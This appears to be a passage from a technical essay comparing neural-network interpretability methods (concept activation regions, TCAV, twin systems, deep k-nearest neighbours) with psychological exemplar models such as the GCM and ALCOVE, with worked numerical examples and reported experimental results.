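The region consists of the points where $s(h)$ is positive. The weights $\alpha_n$ and $\alpha'_n$ are never negative, and the striped examples have the same total weight as the comparison examples. Examples well beyond the margin get a weight of zero, so the program can delete them. It keeps the others, called *support vectors*, and their weights.

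The kernel's width affects which examples remain. Suppose two striped examples lie at 0 and 1 on one axis, a comparison example lies at 3, and the classifier must separate the striped examples from the comparison example without errors. With the kernel $e^{-d^2}$, their weights are 0.58, 0.62 and 1.20, so all three are support vectors. With the broader kernel $e^{-d^2/16}$, the weights are 0, 4.52 and 4.52, so the program can delete the example at 0.

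Far from every example, the constant $\beta$ alone determines the classification. With the narrower kernel, $\beta$ is 0.19, so a picture at 50 falls inside the "striped" region even though its nearest neighbour is the comparison example.

A very broad kernel turns the region back into one side of a flat boundary, much as a very low sensitivity turns the GCM into almost a prototype model. The Gaussian kernel is then close to $1 - d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Let $w_i$ be the weight of example $x_i$, with a minus sign for comparison examples. These signed weights add up to zero, so the terms in $\|h\|^2$ cancel:

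$$s(h) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)\cdot h$$

The vector in brackets is a CAV.

### TCAR scores and saliency maps

The *TCAR score* is the share of a class's inputs whose activation vectors lie in the region. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs lie in the region for stripes, the score is 0.9. A similar score compares two concepts by dividing the number of inputs in both regions by the number in at least one.

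TCAV uses the gradient of the class score, so it concerns the effect of stripes on the output, whereas TCAR uses nothing the network computes after the chosen layer. If every zebra photograph shows grass and the layer's activations encode grass, the TCAR score for "grass" can be 1 even if grass has no effect on the zebra score. A high TCAR score is therefore evidence that the concept is present in the class's activations, but much weaker evidence that the network relies on it.

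The method can also produce a saliency map for a concept such as stripes, highlighting the pixels that matter for detecting it. Crabbé and van der Schaar do this with existing techniques such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank or blurred image to the real one. These techniques usually explain a class score, but here they explain the concept density. With Integrated Gradients, the pixel scores add up to the real image's density minus the density of the blank or blurred image.

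The classifier's yes-or-no output has no useful gradient, so it couldn't be used to score pixels. "Concept Activation Regions" first tried a density that included only the support vectors, but the pixel scores often vanished. The paper suggests that the Gaussian kernel falls so quickly with distance that many pictures had no support vector nearby. The final density uses all the examples, up to 250 of each kind, with equal weights. A program that maps the pixel scores must therefore keep examples that the classifier could delete, and the map and the region can conflict for the same picture.

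### Comparison with the GCM and ALCOVE

The density and the classifier correspond to different psychological models.

| | GCM | ALCOVE | Concept density | CAR classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | All | All | All | Support vectors |
| How fast similarity falls | Sensitivity $c$ | Sensitivity $c$ | Kernel width $\sigma$ | Kernel width $\sigma$ |
| Example weights | Equal | Learned, either sign | Equal | Learned, sign fixed by label |
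| Contrast | Other categories | Other categories | Comparison examples | Comparison examples |
| Attention weights | Yes | Yes, learned | None | None |
| Result | Probability from a ratio | Probability from a difference | Difference | Yes or no |

The concept density is closest to the GCM, whose summed similarity is also a density estimate. Because the two example sets are the same size, the concept density is positive exactly where the Gaussian GCM with equal attention gives "striped" a probability above 0.5. In a layer with $M$ units, each attention weight is $1/M$, so a width of $\sigma$ corresponds to a sensitivity parameter of $c = M/(2\sigma^2)$.

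The region itself, and so the TCAR score, matches ALCOVE better, because the classifier and ALCOVE both learn how much each example counts. In the version Kruschke describes in *ALCOVE*, the weights can take any real value, so a striped example could end up counting against "striped". In the support vector classifier, the label fixes the sign of each example's weight, so this can't happen. The classifier also resembles Rosseel's 2002 Reduced EXemplar model, because it discards some of its examples. According to Zubek and Kuncheva, that model's central hypothesis is that people forget or merge exemplars that are too similar to earlier ones. The classifier instead keeps examples that help to fix the boundary, even if they are similar to one another.

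The contrast category is also less natural than in most psychological experiments, where participants learn two categories that the experimenter designed. "Not striped" includes everything without stripes, such as cows and kitchens, so the boundary depends heavily on which of these things the user happened to include.

The most important difference from both models is that the classifier has no attention weights. Suppose striped and plain pictures differ by 2 on one unit, while unrelated variation on 100 other units adds about 200 to the squared distance between any two pictures. The squared distance between two striped pictures is then about 200, and between a striped and a plain picture about 204. With the kernel $e^{-d^2/100}$, the similarities are 0.135 and 0.130. If all attention were on the one relevant unit, the squared distances would be 0 and 4. The classifier can still add up small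 differences over many examples, but it is likely to need more examples than a model that can ignore irrelevant units.

Equal attention has the advantage that rotating the activation space doesn't change the explanations. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this for their method when the kernel depends only on ordinary distance. The result is useful because a rotation, with a matching adjustment to the next layer, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It would not hold with attention weights, which stretch the space along particular axes. Kruschke considers this dependence on axes a strength in a model of people, who tend to take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary. A network's individual units may have no comparable meaning, so equal attention is more reasonable for a layer than for a person.

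### Accuracy of regions and vectors

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two methods on three main datasets. One network recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the concepts were loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. Another classified heartbeats as normal or abnormal, and the concepts were four types of abnormal heartbeat. The third identified 200 species of bird, and the concepts were 112 visual attributes, such as wing colour.

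For each concept, they fitted both classifiers to 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training data, and tested them on 100 others from the test data. They repeated this ten times with different examples for digits and heartbeats. The region classifiers were substantially more accurate overall, and their advantage was greatest in the deeper layers. Their average accuracy was 93 percent in the bird network's penultimate layer.

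In another bird network, ResNet-50, the two methods were similarly accurate: 89 percent for regions and 87 percent for vectors in the penultimate layer, each with an uncertainty of about one point. Flat boundaries also did well in a study of 171,942 men with prostate cancer, which used CARs with a linear kernel to check whether a network that predicted mortality had also learned the five standard cancer grades. The CARs were 90 to 100 percent accurate, but the task may have been easy because the network's inputs included the scores that determine the grade.

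The linear classifier's fitting procedure may account for part of the difference between the methods. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. This was a fair choice, because *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* notes that TCAV's original software also fits a linear support vector machine this way by default, rather than a logistic regression. But fitting the linear classifier with the region classifier's program, set to a linear kernel, would better isolate the effect of the kernel.

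The bird results also don't fit the tiger-and-zebra explanation very well. The bird network's penultimate layer has 2,048 units, so a flat boundary can almost certainly separate 400 training examples perfectly. If vectors did worse on new birds, it was probably because the flat boundary generalized badly, not because no such boundary existed.

For the digits, high accuracy on the loop concept may show only that the network separates the digits. The researchers assigned concepts to whole classes, so every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop. If the layer puts each digit in its own cluster, a Gaussian classifier can learn any grouping of digits, including an arbitrary one such as 0, 1, 4 and 7. Most of the classifiers passed a permutation test, which refits the classifier after shuffling the concept labels. But the test shuffles the labels of individual pictures, so pictures of the same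 digit can get different labels. A better control would shuffle the labels of whole digits.

### Agreement with the true proportions

The researchers also compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the proportion of each class that has each concept, according to human annotations. The table gives the correlations for each network's penultimate layer.

| Data | TCAR and true proportion | TCAV and true proportion |
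|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Some TCAV scores were misleading as descriptions of the classes. For example, they linked American crows to yellow wings and did not link the digit 2 to curvature.

But the comparison strongly favours TCAR, because a TCAR score estimates this proportion directly. TCAV estimates how often the concept raises the class score, which can differ from the proportion even if TCAV works perfectly. In the heartbeat network, for instance, a single CAV can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1 when the final step is linear, while the true proportions vary. A fairer comparison would count how many members of each class fall on the concept's side of the flat boundary, which would show how much of TCAR's advantage comes from the kernel and how much from counting.

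The correlation for TCAR scores stayed high when the researchers changed the test images. For digits, it fell from 0.99 to 0.90 when they altered every image slightly to mislead the network. For birds, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82 when they replaced the backgrounds.

There was no ground truth to compare the saliency maps with, so the researchers checked whether related concepts gave correlated maps. For digits, the pixel scores for loops and curvature had a correlation of 0.71, which makes sense because loops are curved. Most other pairs of concepts had weak correlations. In some bird pictures, however, the map for breast colour also highlighted pixels outside the breast.

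### Choosing the kernel and stating the result

A CAR requires the user to choose a kernel and its width. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend fitting several kernels and comparing their accuracy on held-out examples. For digits, the Matérn kernel, another function that falls with distance, classified every training example correctly but did worse than the Gaussian on held-out examples. Unrestricted exemplar weights cause the same overfitting in ALCOVE. Support vector classifiers usually limit it by capping each weight, and the user can also adjust this cap.

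The default settings worked well. For the bird concepts, searching over kernels, widths and caps didn't improve on the 93 percent average. The researchers used scikit-learn, whose default width depends on how widely the activations vary. This default keeps the average similarity between two training examples at or above about 0.13, so most judgments draw on many examples rather than a few close neighbours.

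Two equally accurate classifiers can still produce different explanations. If each is wrong on 7 percent of pictures, they can disagree on as many as 14 percent. When the disagreements are mostly in a few species, the TCAR scores for those species may differ considerably.

Small example sets are a more serious limitation. For digits, accuracy levelled off at about 200 examples of each kind, and the researchers advise collecting examples until accuracy stops improving. A user with 50 striped pictures has a quarter as many and needs to set some aside to choose the width. For text, 90 sentences with positive adjectives were enough for 87 percent accuracy, but this figure comes from only 60 test sentences.

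A region is also harder to describe than a direction. If all 400 examples are support vectors, a region in a layer with 2,048 units takes more than 819,000 numbers to describe, while a flat boundary takes 2,049. A CAV provides one direction in which to move a picture's activations to make it more striped, but a region with several clusters may not have a single such direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest using the gradient of the concept density as a local CAV. In the four-animal example, the gradient at (1, 0), halfway between lions and tigers, points up, and the gradient at (−1, 0), halfway between cows and zebras, points down. The dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the class score is a local version of TCAV's directional derivative. Unlike TCAR, it measures the concept's effect on the output, but the result now depends on the photograph's position in activation space.

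### Other non-linear representations

A concept can be non-linear without being a set of exemplars. Two stored averages, one for tigers and one for zebras, would solve the four-animal problem. *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020) considers models of this kind, ranging from one summary point per category to one point per exemplar. CAR's advantage over a single direction is therefore evidence that one vector is too simple for some concepts. To show that individual examples are necessary, an experiment would have to compare CARs with models that store a few averages per concept.

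*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from a possibly non-linear function that gives the degree to which a concept is present, and calculates how a small change in the concept affects the network's prediction. The function could be a small neural network trained on the user's pictures, which it no longer needs after training. Like TCAV, this method measures a concept's influence on the prediction, but it doesn't assume that a single direction represents the concept.

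*TraNCE* (2025) finds concepts automatically in image networks, so the user supplies no example set. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and then reconstructs them. The encoder, which does the compressing, scores a new activation vector's similarity to each of a fixed set of learned vectors. The transformation is non-linear, but the method compares new pictures with these vectors, not with past pictures.

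Linear representations are also still used. Elisha and colleagues, for example, chose the difference of means for its robustness. That robustness is a reason to prefer it to other ways of finding a direction, but not to prefer directions to regions.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept representations, includes flat subspaces with one or more dimensions and curved surfaces called *manifolds*. Ideally, a concept's representation should let us extract all the information about that concept and nothing unrelated. The second requirement is hard for CARs to meet, because stored activation vectors of tigers and zebras contain much besides stripes. The benchmark's manifold methods fit smooth curves to the activations, which suits ordered concepts such as the days of the week. The paper leaves unordered concepts, such as kinds of animal, to future work, so the benchmark doesn't yet test curved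 representations on the kind of concept Crabbé and van der Schaar designed regions for.

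## Case-based reasoning and nearest-neighbour explanations

CAVs and CARs start from examples that a user has collected, whereas a *nearest-neighbour explanation* takes its examples from the network's training data. When a network labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation shows a few training photographs that produced similar activations. Exemplar theory describes human judgment in much the same way. In the late 1980s, computer scientists turned the theory's generalized context model into learning programs, which belong to the same family as the case-based systems that now retrieve examples to explain neural networks.

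### Programs that learn where to attend

The GCM assumes that people shift their attention toward the dimensions that help them classify, but Nosofsky didn't describe a procedure for finding good attention weights. *Learning Relative Attribute Weights For Instance-Based Concept Descriptions* (Aha and McNulty, 1989) supplied one. Its program, GCM-SW (for "single set of weights"), stores every training item. After classifying a new item, it finds the most similar stored item in the predicted category and uses the comparison to give credit to each attribute.

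If the guess was right, an attribute earns more credit the more closely the two items match on it. If the guess was wrong, an attribute earns more credit the more they differ on it, because attention to that attribute would have made the misleading item seem less similar. An irrelevant attribute should earn about half of the possible credit by chance, so the program subtracts a half from each attribute's share:

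$$w_m \propto \max\Big(\frac{\text{credit earned by } m}{\text{credit possible}} - 0.5,\; 0\Big)$$

It then scales the weights to sum to 1, as in the GCM.

Aha and McNulty illustrate this with the concept "PhD student" and three yes-or-no attributes: being enrolled, having a master's degree and being married. The program has seen four people, including one PhD student with all three attributes. The next person is married but isn't enrolled and has no master's degree, and the program mistakes them for a PhD student. Enrolment and the degree earn credit because this person differs from the real student on both, while marriage earns none. Next, the program correctly classifies an unmarried, enrolled student without a master's degree. Only enrolment earns credit, and the formula now gives it all the attention.

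In a simulation with 12 yes-or-no attributes, only one of which mattered, the program learned much faster with this procedure than with equal weights. But one set of weights can't suit every concept, because enrolment is much more useful for predicting whether someone is a PhD student than whether they are married. Aha and McNulty therefore built GCM-MW ("multiple sets of weights"), which learns separate attention weights for each concept. It learned faster than GCM-SW when five overlapping concepts each depended on a different attribute.

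### A set of attention weights for each exemplar

Even within one concept, an attribute can matter more for some items than for others. Aha and Goldstone (1990), in *Learning Attribute Relevance in Context in Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, give the example of predicting whether a pro-life politician will endorse a bill on abortion rights. The politician's voting record is usually informative, but less so if most constituents are pro-choice, and more so if the politician isn't seeking re-election.

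The GCM-ISW model ("instance-specific weights") gives each exemplar its own attention weights. These determine which differences make a new item dissimilar to that exemplar, unlike the exemplar weights in ALCOVE, which determine how strongly an exemplar counts toward a category.

Such weights can be misleading far from the exemplar. If an exemplar gives all its attention to height, an item of the same height will seem identical to it, however much the two differ in width. GCM-ISW therefore mixes the exemplar's own weight, $u_m(y)$, with the weight for the whole concept, $v_m$:

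$$w_m(x, y) = g\,u_m(y) + (1 - g)\,v_m, \qquad g = (1 - |x_m - y_m|)^{0.5}$$

Here $x$ is the new item, $y$ is the exemplar, and attribute values run from 0 to 1. Suppose the exemplar's weight is 0.9 and the concept's is 0.5. If $x$ and $y$ differ by 0.19 on the attribute, $g$ is 0.9 and the mixed weight is 0.86. If they differ by 0.96, $g$ is 0.2 and the mixed weight falls to 0.58.

Aha and Goldstone tested GCM-ISW on artificial concepts that each consisted of five separate regions, with a single relevant attribute in each region. After up to 250 training items, GCM-ISW was significantly more accurate than GCM-MW. It also did as well as the simpler models on the problems that suited them, so the extra flexibility didn't slow its learning there.

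### Attention that varies across the space

People were similarly flexible. In *Concept Learning and Flexible Weighting*, Aha and Goldstone (1992) taught 40 undergraduates to classify squares that varied in size and in the position of a line inside them. Each of two experiments had 12 training items in two clusters. In the first experiment, line position separated category A from category B among the larger squares, and size separated them among the smaller ones. Participants practised until they had classified the whole set without errors four times, then classified all 64 combinations of size and position.

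Four new items in each experiment were critical because they were about as close to the A items as to the B items. In the first experiment, 90 percent of participants classified each of the two critical items near the small squares by size. Of the two near the large squares, 70 percent classified one by line position, and 80 percent classified the other that way. The second experiment moved the clusters, and between 85 and 90 percent of participants again followed the locally relevant dimension. This ruled out the possibility that people had just seen an unusually large difference between the particular sizes and positions that marked the boundaries in the first experiment.

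The table compares the participants' responses with three models. GCM-NW ("no weights") gives every attribute equal attention.

| Model | Attention weights | Correlation with responses, first experiment | Second experiment | Critical items on which it matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCM-NW | Equal | 0.65 | 0.68 | 4 of 8 |
| GCM-SW | One learned set | 0.66 | 0.66 | 2 of 8 |
| GCM-ISW | A set for each exemplar, mixed with a general set | 0.81 | 0.85 | 8 of 8 |

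GCM-ISW has six free parameters and GCM-NW has three, so a somewhat better correlation would be only weak evidence for GCM-ISW. The critical items are stronger evidence, because the simpler models cannot stretch the space in only one region, whatever their parameter values. GCM-ISW's predictions were still less extreme than people's choices. In the first experiment, the share of participants who chose B ranged from 0 to 95 percent across the 64 items, while the model's probabilities ranged from 17 to 78 percent.

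The participants' own accounts also suggest a different explanation. In the first experiment, 15 of 20 said they first checked whether the square was big, then looked at the line if it was and examined the size more carefully if it wasn't. Someone could follow this two-branch rule without remembering any individual square. The experiments are therefore good evidence that attention varies by region, but much weaker evidence that people attach it to individual exemplars. Aha and Goldstone planned models with one set of weights per region, which they said would blur the distinction between rules and exemplars.

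### Twin systems

*Case-based reasoning* solves a new problem by retrieving similar stored cases and adapting their solutions. A case-based system for estimating house prices, for example, might find a similar house nearby, adjust its price for an extra bedroom, and store the result for later use. Programs such as GCM-SW perform only retrieval and classification. Both kinds of system depend heavily on how much each feature counts in the comparison, so a system that gives more weight to floor space than to location can retrieve the wrong houses.

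In a *twin system*, a neural network makes the predictions and a case-based system explains them. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) specifies that the two run separately on the same data, and that the case-based system receives a description of what the network has learned, usually as feature weights. This definition excludes pipelines in which a network extracts features and a case-based system makes the prediction. The survey began with 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that met the definition, describing 21 different systems.

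Keane and Kenny trace the earliest twin systems to 1999, including work by a South Korean group that compared several ways of extracting feature weights. One was to set a feature to zero and measure how much the network's prediction changed. The group also distinguished *global* weights, which stay the same for every query, from *local* weights, which vary across the space. GCM-SW has global weights and GCM-ISW has local ones. The group found that local weights worked markedly better, but their local method required a specially trained network, so it couldn't explain an existing one.

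### Contributions as attention weights

The same two researchers introduced a local method for ordinary networks. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare cases by their *feature contributions* instead of their activations. If a layer feeds directly into the class scores, the contribution of unit $m$ is its activation multiplied by its connection weight to the predicted class:

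$$g_m(x) = u_m x_m$$

Suppose a layer has three units that respond to stripes, grass and brightness, with connection weights to "zebra" of 2, 0.5 and 0. The table compares a new photograph with two training photographs. The network classifies all three as zebras.

| | Activations | Contributions | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph | (3, 4, 5) | (6, 2, 0) | | |
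| Darker photograph, same stripes | (3, 4, 1) | (6, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Equally bright, fainter stripes | (1, 4, 5) | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 |

A search by activations retrieves the photograph with fainter stripes, while a search by contributions retrieves the darker one, because brightness has no effect on the zebra score. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) write that their twin systems differ from most other methods that explain by example mainly because they compare contributions rather than activations.

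When two cases have the same predicted class, the distance between their contributions is

$$\|g(x) - g(y)\| = \sqrt{\sum_m u_m^2\,(x_m - y_m)^2}$$

This is the GCM's straight-line distance with attention weights proportional to $u_m^2$. In the example, the weights are 0.94 for stripes, 0.06 for grass and 0 for brightness. Each class has its own connection weights and therefore its own attention weights, as in GCM-MW. The attention weights here come from the network, whereas psychologists usually estimate them from people's responses.

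The equivalence no longer holds when the predicted classes differ, because each case then uses a different set of connection weights. Suppose a layer has two units, with weights of (1, −1) to "zebra" and (−1, 1) to "horse". A photograph with activations (3, 2.9) is narrowly classified as a zebra, and its contributions are (3, −2.9). Another with activations (2.9, 3) is narrowly classified as a horse, and its contributions are (−2.9, 3). The photographs are only 0.14 apart in activations but 8.3 apart in contributions. A much clearer zebra, with activations (6, 1), is 3.6 away from the first photograph in contributions, so the search ranks it as a closer match than the near-identical horse. No set of attention weights in the GCM could separate two almost identical items in this way.

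Many networks have several layers between the chosen units and the output, so a unit has no single connection weight to a class. For these networks, Kenny and Keane estimate each unit's contribution with techniques normally used to produce saliency maps. They got their best results with DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value and passes the difference in the output back through the layers.

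### How closely the twins agree

Kenny and Keane measured *agreement*, the share of test items for which the case-based system and the network give the same answer. They began with seven tabular datasets, including Connect-4 board positions and breast tumour records. Before each test, they removed the training cases the network misclassified, so every remaining case had the label the network would give it.

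| How the search weights features | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Equally | 0.911 |
| Globally, by setting a feature to zero | 0.944 |
| Globally, by changing a feature slightly | 0.949 |
| Globally, by the network's connection weights | 0.954 |
| Locally, by a linear model fitted around the query | 0.933 |
| By contributions, estimated with DeepLIFT | 0.990 |

The figure for connection weights covers only the four two-class data sets. On those four, equal weighting had a mean agreement of 0.947, so connection weights improved on it by less than one point. DeepLIFT reached 0.983.

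Contributions had a larger advantage over activations in image networks. Across five tests with handwritten digits, clothing and small CIFAR-10 photographs, mean agreement was 0.996 for contributions and 0.849 for activations. In the hardest test, which used features from a 572-layer network, agreement rose from 0.705 with activations to 0.984 with contributions. When Kenny and Keane kept the misclassified training cases, overall agreement was lower but the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

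These numbers are less impressive as evidence about explanations. With more than two classes, the method calculates each case's contributions toward the class the network has already predicted for it, so the network's answer helps select the neighbours whose labels the researchers then compare with that answer. This probably helps explain why agreement was perfect in the three tabular tasks with several classes. Kenny and Keane suggest another possible reason, that networks with several output units have more weights for the method to use.

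High agreement is also weak evidence of a good explanation, because a useless method can achieve it. If a program ignored similarity and picked a random training case from the class that the network predicted, its agreement would be 1.0. The researchers removed the misclassified cases, so the chosen case's label would always match the network's prediction, even if the case had nothing else in common with the query.

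### Deep k-nearest neighbours, layer by layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses the neighbours to determine the prediction, whereas in a twin system they have no effect on it. After training the network as usual, the method passes every training example through it and saves the activation vector from each layer. To classify a new input, it finds the $k$ nearest training examples separately at each layer and collects their labels.

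Suppose a network has three layers and $k$ is 5. For a new photograph, the neighbours are three zebras and two tigers at the first layer, four zebras and one tiger at the second, and five zebras at the third. The program calculates a *nonconformity* score for each label by counting the neighbours that don't have it. "Zebra" scores 3 out of 15 and "tiger" scores 12.

To decide whether 3 is unusually high, the program uses a *calibration set* of labelled examples held back from training. It calculates each example's nonconformity with its correct label. If 40 of 100 examples score 3 or more, "zebra" gets a value of 0.40. If two score 12 or more, "tiger" gets 0.02. The program chooses the label with the highest value, and that value is the prediction's *credibility*. Its *confidence* is 1 minus the second-highest value, here 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

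A credibility of 0.40 means that 40 percent of the calibration examples had no more support from their neighbours than this photograph did. It is not the probability that the photograph shows a zebra. Ordinary inputs can therefore have middling credibility, and only very low values are a warning.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the credibility score on inputs unlike the training data, such as distorted pictures and pictures from classes the network had never seen. Average credibility was below 10 percent, while the network's own probability for its answer was between 20 and 50 percent. Credibility was also low for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. An altered panda may still have pandas as neighbours in the early layers but school buses in the later ones, which raises its nonconformity. Attackers who knew about the method often had to change what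 a picture visibly showed to change the prediction.

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) applies the method to text with a simpler score, *conformity*, which is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class. In the zebra example, conformity would be 12 out of 15, or 80 percent. The paper uses this score to estimate how important each word is to a classification. A network's own probability is a poor basis for such estimates because it can stay high even when the text has become meaningless.

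### A cut-off and a graded sum

Papernot and McDaniel describe the retrieved training inputs as both exemplars and prototypes. The inputs are exemplars in the psychological sense, since the program stores them individually and uses them to classify new inputs. A new input's nearest neighbour can also change when the stored examples change but their mean does not. Suppose the striped examples have activations {1, 7} and a comparison example has 8. The nearest neighbour of a new picture at 7 is then a striped example. If {3, 5} replaces {1, 7}, the mean is still 4, but the nearest neighbour is now the comparison example.

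The GCM adds up graded similarities to every exemplar, whereas $k$-nearest-neighbour classification gives one vote to each of the $k$ nearest exemplars and none to the rest. Suppose a new item is 0.1 away from an A item and 1.0 and 1.1 away from two B items. With $k = 3$, the vote is two to one for B. The GCM with $c = 3$ gives A a probability of 0.90, because the A item is much closer. The two methods converge when $k$ is 1 and $c$ is very high, since both then assign the label of the nearest item.

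Because of the cut-off, adding one training example can also remove another's vote by pushing it out of the $k$ nearest. In the GCM, a new exemplar adds to its category's total but does not change how similar older exemplars are to the item being classified.

An input far from all the training data still has $k$ neighbours at every layer, and their votes count equally at any distance. If they are all zebras, the input is rated credible. Papernot and McDaniel's results suggest that neighbours of strange inputs usually disagree, but the score includes no direct check on distance. The GCM can similarly assign an item to a category with high probability even when the item is far from every stored exemplar.

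A cut-off does help explanation by limiting the number of examples a reader has to see. If a classifier gives votes to only three neighbours in one layer, showing those three reveals all the cases behind its decision. Showing the top three exemplars of a graded model can be much less informative. Suppose the model stores 400 examples, of which the closest three each have a similarity of 0.5 and the others each have 0.13. The top three then supply about 3 percent of the total similarity, so a reader who sees only those three misses most of what determined the model's answer.

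### Which part of the system decides by exemplars

The case-based half of a twin system is an exemplar model. It stores individual cases, compares each new item with them, and has something like attention weights. This doesn't make the network one, because after training the network's predictions depend only on its connection weights. Deleting every training picture would leave those predictions unchanged, but the case-based half would have nothing to retrieve.

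Deep k-nearest neighbours decides by exemplars, because deleting the neighbours can change its prediction. Its explanations are faithful in the sense that the neighbours shown to the reader are the ones used to make the prediction. But they explain the new classifier, not the original network. If the original network would have classified an image as "horse" and the neighbours' labels favour "zebra", the zebras don't explain the network's answer. The network provides the spaces in which the program measures distance, much as AlexNet provided a space for the psychological models of photographs.

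Neighbours also don't show which training pictures shaped the network. Testing whether a picture mattered would require retraining the network without it, and the picture most similar to the query may have mattered little. For example, in the penalized logistic regression used to fit CAVs, an example's coefficient is proportional to the classifier's error on it, so a typical zebra that the classifier gets almost perfectly right has a coefficient near zero. Decomposing a network's output into a sum over its training examples addresses this influence.

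### Whether neighbours show which features the network used

Neighbours might still show what the network responded to in the query, even if it never used them. Contributions have an advantage here. If a neighbour and the query have the same predicted class and the same contributions in a layer that feeds directly into the output, they get the same class score, and each unit adds the same amount to it. The neighbour therefore matches the query in how the network's final step produced the score.

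A retrieved example can match the query in how much each unit contributes but differ in what activated those units. For instance, a unit that responds to stripes might also respond to the bars of a fence. A picture of a zebra behind a fence could then retrieve one of a zebra with bold stripes, and a reader would conclude that the network had recognized the animal's coat. The unit contributes the same amount in both pictures, but earlier layers activated it in response to the bars in the first and the coat in the second.

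Changing the input is a better test than measuring agreement. If the retrieved zebras suggest that the network used stripes, blurring the stripes in the query should lower the zebra score more than blurring the grass does. A method that retrieves random zebras would not consistently predict such effects. Kenny and Keane include no such test in their experiments, and they describe twin systems as arguably much closer to justifying an output than to revealing how the network produced it. On that view, a retrieved case is evidence that the answer is reasonable, as when a surveyor supports a valuation with the prices of similar houses.

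### What people learn from the examples

A reader also has to work out what a retrieved picture is an example of. Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, argues that examples mislead when it is unclear which of their features matter. A photograph of a robin in a birch tree can be an example of robins or of birches, and it also has a particular pose, background and light. Mann contrasts this photograph with a field guide drawing, which shows a typical bird, emphasizes its distinctive features and leaves out the rest. In her view, most explanation methods for image classifiers produce something closer to the photograph. She reserves "exemplar" for examples that someone has chosen or designed to avoid this problem, a usage quite different from the one in psychology.

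Showing more neighbours only partly helps the reader identify the features the network used, because neighbours can also share irrelevant features with the query by chance. Suppose a query picture has 100 irrelevant features, and each neighbour independently shares any one of them with a probability of one half. On average, three neighbours will all share about 12 of these features with the query. The reader can rule out most of the irrelevant features but can't tell the remaining dozen from the ones the network used.

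Mann's remedies include pointing out the relevant features and showing a contrasting case, such as a red-breasted flycatcher beside a robin. Kenny and Keane do both for a handwritten 4. They highlight the gap at the top, the region that contributed most, and report that the nearest case from another class is a 9, where a stroke closes the gap. But a field-guide drawing is useful only if it emphasizes what the classifier responds to. If the classifier relied on the birch, a clean drawing of a robin's red breast would be a worse explanation than a cluttered photograph.

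Researchers have often neglected to test whether neighbours help people in practice. Keane and Kenny note that case-based reasoning has long been called naturally transparent, though researchers haven't always tested this on users. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues reported three user studies of a twin system for handwritten digits. They varied whether participants saw examples from the training data, and they varied the network's error rate from 3 to 60 percent. According to a summary by Keane and colleagues, the examples made people judge the network's incorrect answers more favourably, but didn't make their view of a network that made errors less negative.

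Making incorrect answers seem more reasonable could be good or bad. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network reads a 6 as a 0, and the three retrieved neighbours are zeros that look rather like sixes. Someone who sees them may correctly conclude that the mistake was understandable. But the same effect could be harmful when a doctor is supposed to catch a system's mistakes. The ratings also don't show whether participants learned which features the network used. An experiment like the TCAV caption study would test that better, because its researchers could mark participants' answers right or wrong.

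Pairs of cases with different outcomes may make the relevant features easier to identify. Keane and colleagues describe a method that searches tabular data for two stored cases that differ in at most two features but have different outcomes, then applies the same differences to the query. A farmer whose predicted grass yield is 23 tons might learn that doubling the fertilizer would raise it to 28. A similar past week with a yield of 22.5 tons would support the prediction, but the farmer couldn't tell from that week alone whether the weather or the fertilizer mattered. Such pairs are rare among images, because two photographs of different animals differ in thousands of pixels.

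## What happens when the concept examples are changed

Two people who each collect 50 pictures of striped things will choose different pictures. One may include more shirts and fewer tigers, or add an unusual picture that the other would not have considered. How much these differences matter depends on how the method represents the concept. The effect is easiest to see when only one picture changes.

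### One outlier among fifty

Suppose $n$ examples have the mean $\bar{x}$, and the user removes the example $x_i$. The mean shifts by

$$\frac{n\bar{x} - x_i}{n-1} - \bar{x} = \frac{\bar{x} - x_i}{n-1}$$

If a method scores a new picture $x$ by its dot product with the mean $\bar{x}$ of $n$ examples, removing example $x_i$ changes the score by $(\bar{x} - x_i) \cdot x/(n-1)$. The score changes for every picture whose activation vector isn't perpendicular to the shift in the mean. An unweighted sum of similarities loses only the term $k(x_i, x)$. If the kernel $k$ falls with distance, that term matters only for pictures near $x_i$.

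Suppose a layer has two units, 49 striped examples lie at (2, 0), and an outlier lies at (2, 10). The mean is (2, 0.2) with the outlier and (2, 0) without it. The table shows both the dot product with the mean and the sum of similarities under the kernel $e^{-d^2}$.

| New picture | Dot product, with outlier | Without | Gaussian sum, with outlier | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 49.00 | 49.00 |
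| (2, 10) | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (2, −10) | 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (2, 100) | 24 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Gaussian sum changes for only one of these four pictures, the one at the outlier's position. The dot product changes most for the picture at (2, 100), which is farthest from all the examples.

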